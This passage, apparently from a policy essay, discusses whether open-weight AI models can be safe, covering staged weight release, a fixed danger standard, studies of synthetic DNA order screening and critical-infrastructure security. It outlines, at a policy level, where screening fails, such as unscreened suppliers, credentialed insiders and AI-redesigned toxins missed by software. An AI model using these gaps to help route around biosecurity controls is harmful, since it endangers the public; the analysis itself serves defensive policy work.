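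*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, proposes conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. For the most sensitive uses, only verified users might get the weights. This is reasonable in principle, but verified users can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

The proposal also needs a fixed standard of danger. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe to publish partly because, even after OpenAI had deliberately trained it for malicious tasks, it was no more dangerous than existing models. If every developer uses that test and allows itself a small increase, the danger can grow substantially without any single release adding much. Ten releases that each raised the danger by 5% would together raise it by 63%. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, an earlier proposal from the same think tank, would require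 credible evidence that the risks of a particular release can be controlled. That standard wouldn't loosen as competitors released more dangerous models, but developers in every country with a leading open model would have to accept it.

### Barriers outside the model

Someone planning a biological attack may need materials as well as advice, and controls on access to those materials work whether the advice comes from a jailbroken, stolen or open model. Petropoulos and colleagues call for more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone would usually need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is before making anything dangerous.

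The published evidence suggests that screening can work much better than it has in practice. Researchers led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised test orders for pieces of a historic pandemic virus. A Microsoft-led team, Wittmann and colleagues, reported in Science in 2025 that screening software missed many toxins that AI tools had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. This second test took place entirely on computers, so it did not measure whether suppliers use the software properly.

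Imperfect screening can still offset some of the help from AI. Stopping nine dangerous orders in ten would cancel out a tenfold rise in attempts, but stopping only two in 38 would cancel out almost nothing. Each blocked order can also alert the authorities to the customer, unlike a refusal from a model running on someone's own computer.

Screening is weakest against the people whom classifiers also struggle to stop. A scientist at a recognised institute may have a plausible reason to order a dangerous sequence and would pass most identity checks. An attacker who already has a pathogen doesn't need to order its DNA. Some suppliers don't screen, so a customer whom one company turns away can try another, unless governments make screening compulsory and suppliers tell each other which orders they have refused.

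Cyber attacks need no materials that a supplier could withhold, so the barrier outside the model has to be the security of the target. Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter standards for critical infrastructure such as power grids and nuclear plants. Repairing a flaw helps whichever model the attacker uses, and the best time to find flaws is in the months before open models catch up.
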